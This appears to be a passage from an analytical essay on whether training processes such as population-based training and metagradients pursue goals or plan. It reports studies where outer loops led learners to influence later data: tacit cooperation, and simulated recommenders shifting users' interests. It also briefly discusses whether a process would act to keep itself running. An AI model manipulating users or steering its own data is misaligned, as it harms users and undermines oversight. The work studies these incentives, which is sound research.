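Krueger and colleagues investigated two possible explanations. The first is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. When they replaced population-based training with a trial-and-error method that increased the total reward over the last T rounds, the learners cooperated only if T was greater than 1. But population-based training had led to cooperation even when T was 1. The second is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation tends to occur alongside high rewards. To test this, they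 used a learner that had no outer loop and estimated only the immediate reward of each move. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. The learner always learned to defect without an artificial starting point, but the result shows that cooperation can arise without looking ahead.

In a second test, learners predicted two random numbers that both average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for each, but if the prediction for one number is above 0.5, the other number is certain to be zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Keeping one prediction just above 0.5 reduces this to about 1.25 from the second step on. Here too, learners with the outer loop often gave up some present accuracy to make later numbers easier to predict, while those without it almost never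 did.

Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely prevented this, because one learner's sacrifice then benefited a different learner. Cooperation fell almost to its level without the outer loop, although groups of ten learners with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

This remedy did not work in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and people came back more often if the articles interested them. The outer loop selected the most accurate of 20 recommenders after every ten steps. Accuracy improved sooner than without the outer loop, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop was associated with larger changes in interests when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller changes when it was below. Krueger and colleagues built the influence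 on users into the simulation, so the result is evidence that an outer loop can increase such influence, but it doesn't show how much this happens in real services.

### What carries over to metagradients

Population-based training doesn't simulate the future or calculate a metagradient. Part of the result still applies to metagradients, because a derivative can also reflect a later benefit. Suppose an outer loop adjusts the probability c that a learner cooperates, and the inner loop barely changes c between rounds. The derivative of expected reward with respect to c is −½ if the outer loop scores the present round, and 1 − ½, or +½, if it scores the next round. A longer horizon therefore changes the learner from defecting to cooperating, as it did with the trial-and-error outer loop.

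A metagradient can contain an incentive to influence later data only if the derivative passes through the effect of one round on the next. When Engstrom and colleagues selected training images, for example, the model's predictions could not change which images were in the pool. The metagradient therefore contained no such incentive, even if people might one day use the model in a setting where its predictions do affect later data. Population-based training can favor this influence without a model of it. If a learner benefits from changing its environment, its score rises and the outer loop copies the learner.

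Metagradients also miss some benefits that selection can find. In the prediction test, nothing changes until a prediction crosses 0.5. The derivative is zero on either side of that threshold, so it provides no signal for moving a prediction from 0.1 to 0.2. Selection can still succeed if one learner in a large population happens to make a prediction that crosses 0.5.

What the outer loop can adjust matters too. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training has unusually direct control because it copies the learners' weights as well as their settings. Favouring cooperation would be much harder for an outer loop that tunes only a learning rate. MAML and unrolled adversarial training also adjust weights, so they have similar control. Unrolled adversarial training is intended to influence the other network's later behaviour.

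### When it helps to speak of a goal

In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps predict what it will do. The alternatives are to predict its behavior from physics or from its design. Dung uses this idea to define a minimal kind of goal-directedness. Saying that a chess program aims to capture the queen sometimes helps us predict its moves, but saying that a pocket calculator wants correct answers doesn't help us predict its output.

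A few lines of algebra predict everything in the two-weight example, so talk of goals is unnecessary there. But nobody can follow every update in the training of a large model, so it is useful to know that an outer loop will probably find data weights that lower the loss on its target set. It is also useful to know that ordinary training will probably lower its own loss. By Dennett's standard, then, almost any training process that works has a goal in the minimal sense, whether or not it looks ahead.

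Such predictions depend on how accurately the goal is described. Someone who thinks that the outer loop in the two-weight example aims for the lowest possible final loss will expect the loss to reach zero, but it gets stuck at 0.31 if the loop starts from two equal learning rates. It is more accurate to say that the loop makes small changes that lower the loss after two updates. But that is almost a description of the algorithm, so predictions based on it rely mostly on knowing the design.

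Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One proposed measure is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a certain score. They object that if a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random fits the assumption as well as any other. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Looking inside a system may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' weights could identify the task no better than chance.

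Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is weaker for a training process than for a mouse, because the score is in the code. Several descriptions can still fit the same score. In data weighting, the outer loop could be described as aiming for a low loss on the target examples or as aiming for a good model. Mislabelling the target examples can distinguish the two. The outer loop will then give more weight to training data that reproduce the wrong labels, so it is pursuing a low loss on those examples and not a good model. Some ambiguities have no test this simple, but Rajcic and Søgaard's examples don't show that this is true of all of them.

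### How much depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, which is a set of prior choices. They begin with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Applying these conditions requires choosing where the boundary lies, which causes to consider, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Training follows a fixed formula if the boundary encloses only the update rule, but if it also encloses the outer loop, the formula's settings change in response to results.

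Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test similarly depends on which variables are in the model. If the model leaves out what an agent values, the test will identify the causes of that thing as the agent's goals. This explains why people can disagree about the role of a meta-objective. Improving the meta-objective is the goal in a model that contains only the two loops, but it becomes a means once the model includes the engineers, who would replace the meta-objective if it stopped leading to useful networks.

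The purpose of a question can favour one frame over another, so Abel and colleagues go too far, for many practical questions, in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. Someone who wants to know whether a training run will recover from a fault overnight, with nobody in the building, should leave the engineers out of the frame. Once a frame is chosen, the answer is a matter of fact. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Likewise, once we have decided to ask how the outer loop responds to reversed updates, it is a fact that the loop moves the learning rate to −0.1009.

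### Natural selection as a comparison

Biologists have long faced a similar problem. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) notes that popular accounts of evolution describe "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is generally justified, but that treating natural selection as one often goes too far and causes confusion. A biologist can usefully say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself without implying that evolution wanted to protect the cactus. By the same reasoning, if a trained network behaves as if it has a goal, that is not evidence that its training process has one.

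Okasha argues that an organism is like an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Unrolled adversarial training as a whole fits this standard poorly, because the generator's updates lower a score that the discriminator's updates raise. It makes more sense to treat each network's training as a separate candidate for goal pursuit. The two loops in data weighting are more unified, because although they reduce different losses, the outer loop adjusts the inner loop to reduce the outer loss. Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees and that people remain agents despite plenty of inner conflict. A divided training process could therefore still count as goal-pursuing, but one needs to say which part has which goal.

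Training differs from evolution in two ways that make it more reasonable to speak of goals in training. First, a training process has an explicit score, and a small enough step against the exact metagradient lowers the simulated loss, whereas Okasha finds no general theoretical justification for the claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Second, unrolled adversarial training responds to simulated effects before the real ones occur, while natural selection depends on effects that have already occurred. Population-based training is closer to evolution in the second way, because it copies learners that have already done well.

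### From planning to goals and back

While an outer loop is running, it changes the meta-parameters because of their effect on the score, which is goal-pursuit in the broad sense. That doesn't show that it has a lasting goal. The program has no tendency to keep its score from one job to the next, and if engineers reverse the score, it will make a model worse by the same method. A car's navigation system similarly plans a route to any address the driver enters and has no destination of its own. The outer loop's score comes from someone else, but so do many human purposes, so that alone wouldn't rule out a lasting goal.

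It also doesn't follow that the process will act to keep itself running. In the methods described so far, the horizon is fixed and the simulation leaves out the outer loop's later steps, so the metagradient can't favour a change for keeping the outer loop going. This argument wouldn't apply to a program that simulated its own continuation and whose score depended on it. Dung treats the ability to become active without someone else's prompting as part of autonomy, a separate dimension of agency. A training program that runs only when an engineer starts it lacks that ability.

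We also can't infer planning from goal-pursuit. The game-playing program that Butlin describes chooses the move with the highest estimated value, without simulating the game first. Its estimates already take later rewards into account because of earlier learning. The learners that became cooperators through population-based training didn't predict anything either. Dung treats goal-directedness and planning as separate dimensions, and points out that even bacteria are goal-directed in the minimal sense because they reliably avoid harmful substances.

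Planning affects how a training process finds ways to improve its score. In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training can favour cooperation only after some learner has cooperated, which is one reason large populations made it more common. A metagradient through two rounds favours cooperation from the first calculation, even if the learner has never tried it. An engineer who wants to prevent cooperation can't rely on the absence of a planner, because selection may still produce it. But if the program plans, watching for early signs of cooperation may give less warning.
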